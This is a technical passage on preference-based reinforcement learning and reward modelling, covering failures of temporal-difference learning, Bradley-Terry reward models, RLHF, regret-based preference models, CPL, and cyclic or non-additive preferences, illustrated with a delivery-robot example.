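In the main example, temporal-difference learning makes this mistake. The example has two states, A and B, and two actions. From either state, action 1 leads to A with probability 0.8 and to B with probability 0.2, and action 2 reverses these probabilities. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it goes from B to B, and 0 otherwise. The best policy is always to take action 2. With a discount of ½, the true values under this policy are 0.64 for A and 1.44 for B.

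The learner has to estimate both values with a single weight w. Its estimate is 2w for A and w for B. It ranks B above A only if w is negative, but both true values are positive.

Weaver and Baxter started the learner at w = −10, with estimates of −20 and −10. These are terrible as values, but they give the optimal policy. The learner then watched that policy in action and adjusted w to reduce its squared error, counting each state by how often the agent visits it. Under the optimal policy, the agent is in A 20% of the time and in B 80%, so the best fit is

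w = (0.2 × 2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 1 × 1.44) / (0.2 × 2² + 0.8 × 1²) = 0.88.

The estimates are now 1.76 for A and 0.88 for B. The average squared error has fallen from about 190 to 0.5, but a greedy agent would now always take action 1 and earn a reward on 4% of its steps instead of 64%.

This example is contrived, because the features rank the states backwards and one weight can't fit two values. With a separate estimate for each state, temporal-difference learning would find the true values and therefore the right order. So Weaver and Baxter looked for the same effect in backgammon, where temporal-difference learning had been very successful. They trained networks by self-play and measured how often each beat a fixed opponent. In about half of the runs, performance rose, dropped noticeably, and then recovered to a win rate of about 80%.

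To find out whether the values were improving during the drop, they took a network from just before it and continued training a copy on the original's games. They estimated the true values of 2,000 positions by playing each one out 200 times. The copy's win rate fell from 46% to 30%. Its value error rose during part of that decline, then fell by half while the win rate kept dropping. So the effect occurs in a real game, though it was temporary in the self-play runs.

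Their remedy, *STD(λ)*, learns relative values. It applies to tasks where every state has at most two possible successors, which they call *siblings*. Ordinary temporal-difference learning moves the estimate J(x) towards r + γJ(y), where y is the next state. If x' and y' are the siblings of x and y, STD(λ) instead moves

J(x) − J(x') towards r + γ[J(y) − J(y')].

The λ controls how far back each correction reaches along the path.

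The method weights each sibling's value by how often the agent goes there. It can't fit the true difference between siblings directly, because the agent follows one path and doesn't see the outcome of the other. In the two-state example, the target for B's lead over A is 0.8 × 1.44 − 0.2 × 0.64, or about 1.02, while the true lead is 0.8. The estimated lead is w − 2w = −w, so w should end up near −1.02. In the experiment, w approached −0.98 from every starting point, which gives the optimal policy.

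The weighting can give the target the wrong sign if the policy strongly favours the worse sibling. Suppose the siblings are worth 3 and 1, and the agent goes to the better one only 20% of the time. The target is then 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, when it should be positive.

Weaver and Baxter also tried both methods on the acrobot, a simulated two-part arm that swings like a gymnast on a high bar. Both methods learned from the behavior of a reasonably good controller that earned a discounted reward of about 24.4. The scoring function had one weight, so it could only reproduce this controller or its opposite, which earned 0.4. Temporal-difference learning produced the opposite, while STD(λ) reproduced the good controller. The researchers had again picked a feature that ranked states backwards, so the result confirms how the failure works but not how common it is. They did not report trying STD(λ)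 on backgammon.

### Learning the order by trying the actions

Without an expert, an agent can get its preferences from a simulator. Fürnkranz and colleagues call their method *preference-based policy iteration*. It works as follows:

1. Choose a sample of states and a starting policy, which can be random.
2. In each state, try each action several times. After the first action, follow the current policy to the end. Each such trial is a *roll-out*.
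3. For every two actions, check whether one did significantly better. If so, record a preference for it in that state.
4. Train a ranker on the recorded preferences. Here it consists of a small classifier for each pair of actions, which takes a state and votes for one of the two. Adding up the votes gives a ranking.
5. Make the top-ranked action in each state the new policy, and repeat from step 2.

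The repetition is necessary because the order of actions depends on what the agent does afterwards. The table shows the delivery robot's action values under three policies when its battery is low, with the highest value in bold.

| Policy followed after the first action | Wait | Deliver | Recharge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always wait | 0 | **0.5** | 0 |
| Always deliver | 0.5 | 1 | **1.75** |
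| Deliver when full, recharge when low | 1 | 1.5 | **2** |

If the robot will only wait afterwards, charging a low battery is pointless, so delivering ranks first. Delivering also ranks first on a full battery, so the next policy is to always deliver. Under that policy a full battery is useful, so recharging now ranks first when the battery is low. Under the resulting third policy, the robot already takes the top-ranked action in each state, so the process stops.

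Preferences collected under an old policy can therefore be wrong for a new one. For example, the preference for delivering over recharging was correct in the first round but wrong in the second. Values can also go out of date, but unlike values, a stored preference does not record how close the decision was. Judgements based on the best achievable consequences do not go out of date when the policy changes.

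Fürnkranz and colleagues compared three versions of policy iteration on two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car out of a valley. The original version recorded a state only if one action was significantly better than all the others. The second used the same information but expressed it as pairs, with the best action preferred to each of the others. The third, the full method, recorded every significant preference, including those between two poor actions.

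In different tests, the agent had 3, 5, 9 or 17 actions to choose from. As the number grew, the first two versions succeeded less often, while the full method's success rate hardly changed. With more actions, neighbouring ones are more alike, so it is rarer for one to be clearly best, but the agent can still tell good actions from bad ones. The second version also trained on pairs but still fell behind, so the full method's advantage came from its extra comparisons, not from the pairwise format.

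The method also works if the agent tries only two actions per state, but it needs more simulated steps to reach the same success rate. This is because two actions give at most one preference, while five can give ten.

In a second study, an agent chose one of four chemotherapy doses each month for six months for simulated cancer patients. It preferred a treatment that the patient survived to one that they didn't. If the patient survived both, it preferred one only if it was better for both toxicity and tumour size, and otherwise did not rank them. On 200 new patients, the learned policy had a significantly lower death rate than any constant dose or a random choice of doses. The study did not compare it with a policy trained on numerical rewards, so it shows that the agent can learn without a reward for death but not that it learns better that way.

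*Ranking Policy Gradient* (Lin and Zhou, 2019) uses a neural network to rank actions. The network gives each action a score that is meaningful only for the ordering, and converts score differences into probabilities as RankNet does. An existing reinforcement learning agent first explores the task. The method then keeps only the runs whose total reward exceeds a threshold, and trains the network to score each action taken in those runs at least 1 higher than the alternatives.

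On several Atari games, this method needed less experience than several leading methods that estimate action values. Ranking was only part of the reason. In tests on Pong, learning from the selected good runs made a substantial difference by itself, and the pairwise loss added a further improvement. The order of actions was enough for the final policy, but finding that order still depended on numbers, because the threshold requires numerical rewards and, in most of the games, the agent that explored was itself a value-based learner.

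Lin and Zhou note that their ranking is inconvenient when the best policy is random. A ranking identifies the best action, but not how often to take the others. Lin and Zhou calculate an action's probability by multiplying its chances of beating each alternative, but these products don't generally add up to 1. For example, three tied actions get ¼ each.

### Comparing pairs from different states

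Delivering is better than waiting in both of the robot's states (4 versus 2 on a full battery, and 1.5 versus 1 on a low one). Yet waiting on a full battery (2) is better than delivering on a low one (1.5), because the full battery is worth so much, and somebody who compares prospects would be right to prefer it. The robot never has to choose between those two pairs, since it can't be in both states at once. But if a dataset contains many comparisons of this kind, waiting will usually beat delivering, and a network that generalises across battery levels could learn to wait.

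Weaver and Baxter constructed a case in which this ruins the policy. They studied *differential training*, a method by Dimitri Bertsekas that runs two copies of a task side by side and learns the difference in value between their current states. Unlike STD(λ), it fits true differences, but many of the pairs of states it compares are never alternatives in any decision.

In their example, the agent always returns to state B, where it chooses whether to head for A or C. With a discount of ½, the values under the best policy are 0.3 for A, 0.6 for B and 1.3 for C. Each state's estimated value is a single learned weight times the state's feature, which is 1 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. Any positive weight correctly ranks C above A, the only comparison that affects the agent's choice, but wrongly ranks B above C. Differential training compares states from two independent copies of the task, which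 pair B with C ten times as often as A with C. It therefore learns a negative weight, and the agent heads for A. STD(λ) compares only A with C at the decision, so it learns a positive weight.

The damage again depends on the model being too limited to get every comparison right. A model with enough capacity could fit all the pairs, but much of its data would be comparisons that no decision needs. If each state has only a few successors, the number of sibling pairs grows in proportion to the number of states, while the total number of pairs grows with the square of the number of states. Where the data has to span different states, a critic (a separate model that estimates V(s)) can remove the state's influence.

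Some decisions require comparisons across states. DeepChess's search compares positions at the ends of different lines of play, and the Towers of Hanoi programs had to choose which state to explore next from all those found so far. These comparisons should measure the quality of the states. An order of states is enough for a chess search because each move leads to a known position. If the next state depends on chance, an order of the possible outcomes may not settle which action is better.

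Deciding whether to accept a double in backgammon takes more than a ranking of positions. When a player offers to double the stakes, the opponent must accept or give up the game and lose the original stake. In the simplest case, accepting is right if the opponent's chance of winning is above 25%, since the expected result is then better than losing the original stake. The opponent can know that this position is better than another without knowing whether its chance of winning is above 25%. Tesauro therefore saw it as an advantage that each half of the comparison network produced an absolute score, although a score learned from comparisons would still have to be converted into a chance of winning.

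The size of a preference also matters when a policy can't choose the best action in every state. Suppose the robot's policy is so simple that it must make a mistake in one of its two states. Delivering on a low battery earns a return 0.5 lower than recharging, while waiting on a full battery earns a return 2 lower than delivering. A learner that only counts wrongly ordered pairs would treat the two mistakes as equally bad. Fürnkranz and colleagues mention a variant of policy iteration by other researchers that avoids this by weighting each error by the value it loses. This weighting requires numerical returns.

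## What does a model trained on comparisons learn?

Developers usually use RankNet's loss to train a scoring network on comparisons. The network gives each state-action pair a number, which most developers call a reward. But the comparisons don't fully determine this number, and what it measures depends on how the labellers judged.

### From win rates to scores

The loss follows from the Bradley-Terry model, under which the winner of a comparison had a chance of σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) of winning. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these chances. Maximum likelihood means choosing the scores that make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

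L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

Suppose labellers compare two actions 80 times and the first wins 60. If the model scores the first action higher by d, the loss is −60 log σ(d) − 20 log σ(−d). The loss is smallest when σ(d) = 60/80, so d = log(60/20), or about 1.10. If the first action wins all 80 comparisons, the loss keeps falling as d grows, and only penalizing large weights or stopping training early keeps the scores finite.

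*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the logistic function. Each response has a true score. Each annotator adds a separate personal bias to each score and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the first response wins with probability σ(r₁ − r₂). If the difference follows a normal distribution, the result is a similar, older model by Thurstone. Scores are therefore measured in units of disagreement between annotators. A lead of 1.10 is about 0.6 standard deviations of the difference in bias, whatever the gap is worth in money or time.

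Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought this method to deep reinforcement learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network scored every step of a clip, and the sum of these scores replaced r in the loss. Meanwhile, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent to maximise the predicted scores, and more clips were taken from the agent's new behaviour. With 700 human comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in simulated robotics tasks. With about an hour of feedback, it taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand.

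### The missing constants

The loss depends only on differences between scores. If the comparisons link all of the robot's state-action pairs, directly or through other pairs, the scores are fixed except for one constant that could be added to all of them. If labellers only compare actions in the same state, no comparison links the full-battery scores to the low-battery scores, so a different constant could be added to the scores in each state.

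Suppose training happens to add 5 to every low-battery score. The same action still scores highest in each state, so a greedy robot behaves as before. But a robot that treats the scores as rewards and adds them up now gets a bonus of 5 for every step it spends on a low battery. Under the true rewards, with γ = ½, it should recharge. With the bonus, it never recharges, because delivering on a low battery forever has a return of 11, while recharging first has a return of at most 9.25.

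Developers fix the constants by convention. Christiano and colleagues shifted the scores to an average of zero. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) requires the scores in each state to sum to zero. Under that rule, the robot's low-battery rewards of 0.5, 0 and 0 would become 0.33, −0.17 and −0.17. Such conventions give a unique answer but add no information about how one state compares with another.

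Comparing across states would add that information. Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses to different prompts for another reason, which is that under their assumptions, scores are further apart on average across prompts than within one, so annotators label more pairs correctly. In one of their examples, annotators get 67.5% of labels right, and doubling the spread of the scores raises this to 77.8%. However, many of the extra correct labels may come from easy pairs, such as a good answer to one prompt and a bad answer to another. Such pairs may not help a model choose between two similar answers to the same prompt.

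### Reward or advantage?

Even with the constants fixed, the learned number may not be a reward. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this total the *partial return* and propose that people instead judge by *regret*, or how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available.

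Write A*(s,a) for the advantage of an action under the best possible policy. It is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for worse ones. The regret of a clip is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed. The two accounts give the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 as

- partial return: σ(Σ r over clip 1 − Σ r over clip 2)
- regret: σ(Σ A* over clip 1 − Σ A* over clip 2).

The partial return and regret models can make opposite predictions. When the battery is low, delivering has a reward 0.5 higher than recharging, but its advantage is 0.5 lower. The partial return model therefore predicts that labellers will choose delivering 62% of the time, and the regret model predicts 38%.

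Knox and colleagues compare two speeding cars, one heading for a brick wall it hasn't hit yet and one that has just escaped a crash with a scrape. Only the second has lost any reward, so the first ranks higher by partial return, but the second ranks higher by regret because its driver did the right thing. Luck doesn't affect regret, so if buying a lottery ticket is a mistake, it is still one when the ticket wins.

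Knox and colleagues then ask whether unlimited comparisons would be enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. If people judge by regret, they prove that the answer is always yes. Clips with zero regret rank above all others and contain only optimal actions, so the top of the ranking reveals which actions are optimal in each state. If people judge by partial return, recovery can fail in three ways:

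- **The labels contain no noise.** Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. Labellers will rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the risk is only worth taking if the prize is above 10. Noisy labels would help here, because the win rates would reveal the size of the gaps.
- **The task can end early.** Comparisons between clips of equal length leave a constant free, and the wrong constant can make the agent avoid finishing.
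- **Each clip is a single step.** The partial return is then just the immediate reward, so the comparisons contain no information about the discount factor.

The last failure applies to any model that compares individual state-action pairs by their rewards. When its battery is low, the robot should recharge if γ is above 0.2 and deliver if γ is below 0.2. Comparisons of immediate reward are the same in both cases, but comparisons by regret differ because the labeller has already taken future rewards into account.

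This failure is mild if the developers know the right discount factor, since they can supply it themselves. The result for regret is also limited, because it assumes that labellers can recognise optimal actions.

To see how people judge, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, with rewards in dollars. They collected 1,812 preferences from the 50 people who passed their checks. The average loss was 0.57 under the regret model, 0.62 under partial return and 0.69 for guessing, which means the person's choice typically got a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively. The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

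The researchers also trained reward functions on these preferences. With little data, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the other model, but with more data both models always led to one. The evidence comes from a single game whose rewards the participants had just learned, so it supports only limited conclusions about human judgement in general.

### Using an advantage as a reward

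If people judge by regret but the developers assume partial return, the same training code still fits a function whose sums explain the preferences. That function is now A* rather than the reward. In a follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when an agent then treats A* as its reward.

Using the learned advantage as a reward does no harm if the advantage is exact. The best action in every state earns 0 and all others earn less, so the agent gets the highest possible return, 0, by always taking the best action, whatever the discount factor. Subtracting V(s) from Q removes the repeated counting of future rewards that makes Q unsuitable as a reward. The agent also learns faster than with the true reward, because the best action in each state already has the highest immediate reward.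 *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) suggests that this may explain why training with the partial return model worked well on preferences from people taught to judge by regret.

A learned advantage has errors, so the best action may score 0.1 or −0.1 instead of 0. This makes no difference to an agent that just takes the top-scoring action. But an agent that maximizes its total score can repeat a loop of actions forever instead of finishing its task if the loop has a positive total. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the task even when it should continue.

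Knox and colleagues compared the two uses in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds. The two performed equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the highest loop total correctly predicted which would do better. The scores moved closer to the right level when the comparisons included steps after the end of the task, where the reward is 0 by definition. Even so, Knox and colleagues consider taking the top-scoring action directly simpler and better.

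They also reinterpret the training of language models. Developers typically train a model to produce the response with the highest score, as if the conversation ended there, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because a response affects the rest of the conversation. If the score is an advantage, it already includes those effects, and choosing the highest-scoring response is correct. This reading assumes that labellers considered how the conversation would continue, which can't be established from the grid-world data.

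### From advantage to policy without a reward model

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) introduces CPL, a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons, without learning a reward or a separate advantage function.

The derivation uses *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning, in which the agent also earns something for keeping its actions random. A number α sets how much this counts. In this setting the best policy π* and its advantage determine each other:

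A*(s,a) = α log π*(a|s).

Hejna and colleagues substitute the right-hand side into the regret model. If a labeller prefers (s,a) to (s',a'), the loss is

−log σ(α log π(a|s) − α log π(a'|s')).

For longer clips, each term becomes a discounted sum over the steps. This is an ordinary supervised learning problem that needs no planning or further interaction with the environment.

The formula also determines the missing constants, because the probabilities of the actions in each state have to add up to 1. Suppose the win rates on a low battery imply that recharging leads delivering by 0.5, and delivering leads waiting by 0.5. With α = 1, only one policy has these gaps. It recharges about 51% of the time, delivers 31% and waits 19%. With α = 0.1, the same gaps give a policy that recharges 99% of the time.

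When both pairs are single steps from the same state, CPL reduces to Direct Preference Optimization, a popular method for training language models. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on a version of CPL that penalizes moving away from a reference policy.

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the best policy given unlimited comparisons from labellers who judge by regret. With limited data, many policies can fit equally well. If the data only compare recharging with delivering, a policy that waits 99% of the time has the same loss as a sensible one, as long as it recharges 1.65 times as often as it delivers. To prevent this, Hejna and colleagues multiply the losing clip's term by a number below 1. Raising the probabilities of both clips then lowers the loss, which draws the policy towards actions in the data.

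"Contrastive Preference Learning" tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks, mainly against P-IQL, which learns a reward from the preferences and then trains a policy on it. With one label per clip, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks when the robot received its state as numbers. When it received images, CPL and P-IQL performed about equally on most tasks. CPL had 2.1 million weights and trained in 10.2 hours, while P-IQL had 9.6 million and took 16.5 hours. However, the labels came from a program that estimated regret, so they matched CPL's assumption that preferences depend on regret.

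CPL had mixed results against P-IQL on four datasets of human preferences about simulated walking and hopping. It scored 109 to P-IQL's 89 on one dataset, but 48 to 72 on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the labels in the second dataset didn't follow the regret model, because one person had produced them using rules planned in advance.

### When the Bradley-Terry assumption is false

All of these methods assume that differences between scores explain the win rates. Training still produces scores even if no set of scores can explain the win rates. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with enough data, training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true win rates. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of error in predicted probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

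The scalar reward model that best fits the data can still rank actions in the wrong order. Suppose that, in some state, action A beats B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. These preferences contain no cycle and give the order A, B, C. But if the data compare every pair equally often, the fitted model ranks B first and predicts that B beats A 61% of the time.

Minimising the loss makes each action's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If labellers compare each pair 100 times, B wins 144 comparisons and A wins 115, so B gets the higher score. If the data left out the comparisons between B and C, the same method would rank A first. The learned scores therefore depend on which pairs the labellers saw as well as on what they preferred.

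Pukdee and colleagues also ran a synthetic test. They altered the win rates so that no set of scores could reproduce them, but kept the closest Bradley-Terry model the same. After 131,072 comparisons, training had recovered that model's scores about as accurately as with unaltered data, but the predicted win rates were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for the unaltered data.

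The assumption holds, for example, when the winning and losing responses to a prompt come from two independent sources. The score of a response is then the logarithm of how many times likelier the winning source is to produce it than the losing source is. The assumption is doubtful when someone writes the winning response by editing the losing one.

Even when the assumption holds, a finite dataset may not cover the differences that matter later. Pukdee and colleagues measure this coverage with a number they call *connectivity*. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of several datasets and tested them on prompts from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose collection. A model trained on the SHP dataset ordered 78.4% of test pairs correctly, compared with 74.0% for one trained on HH-RLHF, which emphasises safety. The HH-RLHF model's scores were further apart, but SHP's connectivity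 was over four times as high. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave the best result, 82.2%. Its connectivity was lower than SHP's, but the gaps between scores were larger.

An agent that only has to pick the best of several responses doesn't need accurate win rates. Sun and colleagues therefore propose *order consistency* as the goal: the learned scores should put responses in the same order as the true ones. They assume only that true scores exist and that annotators are more often right when those scores are further apart, not that the Bradley-Terry model holds. They prove that, under these assumptions, a model that agrees with nearly all the annotations also orders nearly all pairs correctly.

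With typical choices for its constants, however, the theorem requires the model to match 99% of the labels. No model can do that if annotators mislabel about a third of the pairs at random, as in the example with 67.5% correct labels.

Sun and colleagues also propose training an ordinary classifier on individual responses instead of pairs. The classifier predicts whether a response won or lost without seeing its opponent. The score is the classifier's output before conversion to a probability. It reflects how often a response wins in general, so it also depends on which opponents are in the data.

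Luo and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the reward an agent can lose by relying on imperfect scores. In general, if the squared error of the scores falls by a factor of 1,000, this limit falls by only a factor of 10. If the best action is almost always clearly better than the others, the limit falls by a factor of nearly 1,000, because small errors then rarely change which action scores highest. The result covers the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models, as well as models that allow ties.

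### Training on pairs when numbers are available

Developers sometimes have numerical ratings but train on pairs anyway. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies when this helps. Earlier results were mixed. In Christiano and colleagues' Atari tests, for instance, neither approach consistently led to better play.

Lee and colleagues compare two ways of fitting a function f to ratings r:

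- *Value regression* minimises (f(s,a) − r)², averaged over all rated actions.
- *Value-difference regression* minimises [(f(s,a) − f(s,a')) − (r − r')]², averaged over pairs of actions in the same state.

The second method keeps the sizes of the differences between ratings, which a record of wins and losses would discard. Like other same-state comparisons, it can't determine a constant added to every score in a state. This is useful here because anything that raises or lowers all the ratings in a state equally cancels out, but it also means the method can't use the overall level of the ratings.

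Suppose a customer rates ten standard deliveries and one express delivery by a robot. The model represents a standard delivery as 1 and an express delivery as 2, and predicts a rating of θ times that number. The true θ is 1, so express is better, and each rating has noise with a standard deviation of 1.

Value regression uses all eleven ratings. Its estimate of θ is the sum of each rating times its delivery's number, divided by the sum of the squared numbers, which is 10 × 1² + 2² = 14. The estimate has a standard deviation of 1/√14, or 0.27, so it is almost never negative. Value-difference regression learns nothing from comparing two standard deliveries. Its estimate is the express rating minus the average standard rating, with a standard deviation of √(1 + 1/10), or 1.05. If the noise is normally distributed, this estimate is negative about 17% of the time, and the robot then wrongly prefers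 standard delivery.

Now suppose the customer is strict and takes 2 points off every rating. The expected ratings become −1 for standard and 0 for express. Value regression gives an average estimate of (10 × 1 × (−1) + 2 × 0)/14 = −0.71, so it usually ranks standard delivery higher. The difference between the ratings is still 1 on average, so value-difference regression is as accurate as before. Adding a constant to the model would fix value regression for this customer. But one constant isn't enough when the data come from many customers and the strict ones receive a different mix of deliveries.

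Lee and colleagues prove that the same trade-off holds for linear models in general. Taking differences removes error from shared disturbances but can increase error from noise if the data rarely compare the actions that matter.

This held in simulations with 200 states and eight rated actions in each. The actions fell into two groups, and in each state only 2% of the ratings were for the less common group. With no shared disturbance, value regression lost 0.004 less reward per decision than value-difference regression. With a disturbance half as large as the true differences in value, value-difference regression lost 0.019 less, and with one twice as large, 0.249 less. But when each state had ratings for only one group, value-difference regression couldn't compare the groups, and it lost 0.839 more even without a disturbance.

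In another experiment, three existing reward models rated 1,000 responses from a small language model to each of 1,000 prompts. Lee and colleagues trained linear scorers on 800 of the prompts, then used them to pick the best response to each of the other 200. With at least 64 rated responses per training prompt, value-difference regression did better on all three sets of ratings. With 512, it reduced the lost reward by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. These results don't show whether the gain came from removing shared disturbances.

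On 100 competition mathematics problems, a version trained on preferences instead of numerical differences solved 16 with a linear scorer, and value regression solved 15. With a small neural network, they solved 13 and 10, respectively. The test was too small to show which method is better.

Developers can also use the data to choose how to weight the two losses. In the simulations, Lee and colleagues trained models on weighted mixtures of the losses and chose the weight whose model best predicted rating differences in states left out of training. This came close to the better method whenever the data contained both groups of actions in the same state. It did worse when the data didn't, because the check relies on those rating differences.

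## Which preferences can a single score represent?

Training a scoring network always produces scores, even from comparisons that no set of scores can fit. Scores that only have to put the options in the right order exist under weaker conditions than scores that also have to match win rates or margins. These conditions are clearest for a single choice with no later steps.

### When a score exists

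A preference is *complete* if, for any two options, at least one is as good as the other. Any complete and transitive preference on a finite set has a score that orders the options correctly, as Köppel and colleagues' construction showed. A simpler way to build such a score is to count how many options each option beats. If a beats b, then by transitivity a also beats everything b beats, so a's count includes b and everything in b's count, making it at least 1 higher. Completeness and transitivity are also necessary, because any two numbers can be compared and their order never forms a cycle. In *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli similarly build scores for whole trajectories by sorting and numbering them.

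Infinite sets need a further condition. Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that a score exists if the preference is also *continuous*. Roughly, this means that if every option in a sequence is at least as good as y, and the sequence approaches an option z, then z is at least as good as y too. The same must hold for "at most as good".

The standard counterexample is *lexicographic* preference, which works like alphabetical order. Suppose an office manager ranks delivery routes by safety and uses speed only to break ties. Safety and speed can each be any number from 0 to 1. A route with safety 0.5 and speed 1 loses to routes with speed 0 and safety 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on. But those routes approach one with safety 0.5 and speed 0, which loses to the first route, so the preference isn't continuous.

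If safety can be any real number between 0 and 1, no single score can represent a preference that ranks routes by safety first and then by speed. At each level of safety, the fastest route must score higher than the slowest, which leaves a gap between their scores. Gaps for different safety levels can't overlap, because every safer route outranks every less safe one. Each gap would therefore contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are fewer fractions than real numbers between 0 and 1.

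Computers store only finitely many values, so this problem doesn't arise in practice. If safety and speed have two decimal places, 1,000 × safety + speed gives the right order. A network would still have to learn that a 0.01 difference in safety outweighs any difference in speed.

Scores that represent win rates must meet stricter conditions. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes *strong stochastic transitivity*, a property shared by the usual models based on score differences. If a beats b at least half the time, and b beats c at least half the time, then a's win rate against c must be at least as high as the higher of those two rates. The weak version only requires a to beat c at least half the time.

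If a beats b 70% of the time and b beats c 80% of the time, strong stochastic transitivity requires a to beat c at least 80% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model predicts about 90%.

A single score can therefore fail because the preferences form a cycle, because some options are incomparable, or because the margins don't add up.

### Where cycles come from

Suppose the delivery robot can take three routes, which rank as follows:

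| Route | Speed | Safety | Battery use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Lift | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Courtyard | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Someone who picks whichever route is better on two of the three criteria will prefer the corridor to the lift (speed and battery), the lift to the courtyard (speed and safety), and the courtyard to the corridor (safety and battery). The mathematician Kenneth May used this rule in 1954 to explain how students chose between imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Of the 62 students, 17 had cyclic preferences.

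The rule produces cycles because it counts criteria and ignores how much better a route is on each. If the manager instead rated each route on every criterion and added up the ratings, each route would have a single score, and no cycle could arise.

The same table illustrates *Condorcet's paradox*, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 1780s. Suppose three employees each care about a different criterion, so that each column is one person's ranking. Every employee has complete and transitive preferences. But two of the three prefer the corridor to the lift, two prefer the lift to the courtyard, and two prefer the courtyard to the corridor. If developers pool their labels, each of these majority preferences has a win rate of 2/3, and the pooled data contain a cycle that no individual's ranking has.

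### Testing whether margins add up

To test whether scores can explain a set of win rates, first convert each win rate p into *log-odds*, log(p/(1 − p)). This reverses the logistic function, so under the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds L(a,b) of a beating b equal the difference between their scores. The log-odds must then be additive, so around any triangle

L(a,b) + L(b,c) + L(c,a) = 0.

If every triangle in a complete table passes this test, a Bradley-Terry model fits the table exactly. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) applies the test to three win rates of 2/3 in a circle, like those for the routes. Each has log-odds of log 2, so they sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, instead of 0. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair.

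Measured win rates contain noise, so the sum is almost never exactly zero. If each favourite won 60 of 90 comparisons, the standard error of the sum is about 0.39, so a sum of 2.08 is strong evidence that no set of scores fits the preferences. If each won only 6 of 9, the standard error is 1.22, and the same sum could easily be due to chance.

### Splitting a table into scores and cycles

The triangle test shows whether scores fit a table of margins perfectly. *Hodge decomposition*, which Jiang and colleagues brought to ranking, also shows how much of the table the scores explain. It splits the margins into a part that comes from scores and a remainder made up of cycles, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

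Take three items with margins M(a,b) = 2, M(b,c) = 2 and M(a,c) = 1. When the table is complete and every pair counts equally, the best-fitting score of an item is its average margin against all the items, including a margin of 0 against itself:

- a: (0 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1
- b: (−2 + 0 + 2)/3 = 0
- c: (−1 − 2 + 0)/3 = −1

"Best-fitting" here means having the smallest total squared error.

| Pair | Margin | Score difference | Remainder |
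| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a over b | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| b over c | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| c over a | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The remainder is a pure cycle, in which each item beats the next by 1. The squared margins add up to 9. The score differences account for 6 of this, and the cycle accounts for the other 3, or a third of the total.

Yet the preferences are transitive, and the scores give the right order but the wrong sizes. For the three routes, by contrast, the scores are all 0 and the whole table is cyclic.

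If some pairs have no comparisons, there can also be a *harmonic* part. Suppose labellers compare four items only in a ring: a with b, b with c, c with d, and d with a. If each item beats the next, the preferences form a cycle of four, but we can't detect it by checking triangles because no three items have all been compared with one another. Jiang and colleagues' method can still score the items in such incomplete tables. The scores generalise the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each option ranked below it.

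### Transitive but not additive

Game results often have this pattern. Chess uses Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry scores on a different scale. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes games among three players in which player 1 beats each of the others with probability γ, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability δ. If γ and δ are both above ½, the players have a clear order. But the log-odds of 1 beating 2, 2 beating 3 and 3 beating 1 sum to the log-odds of δ, because the two terms for player 1 cancel. Bradley-Terry scores require this sum to be zero, which happens only if δ = ½.

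Elo can even rank players in the wrong order, as the fitted Bradley-Terry model in the previous section did when it ranked action B above action A. If every pair plays equally often, this happens whenever δ > 3γ − 1, because player 2 then wins more games overall than player 1 despite usually losing to player 1.

Bertrand and colleagues give each player two numbers, a strength s and a consistency c, and model the margin between players i and j as

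M(i,j) = cᵢcⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ).

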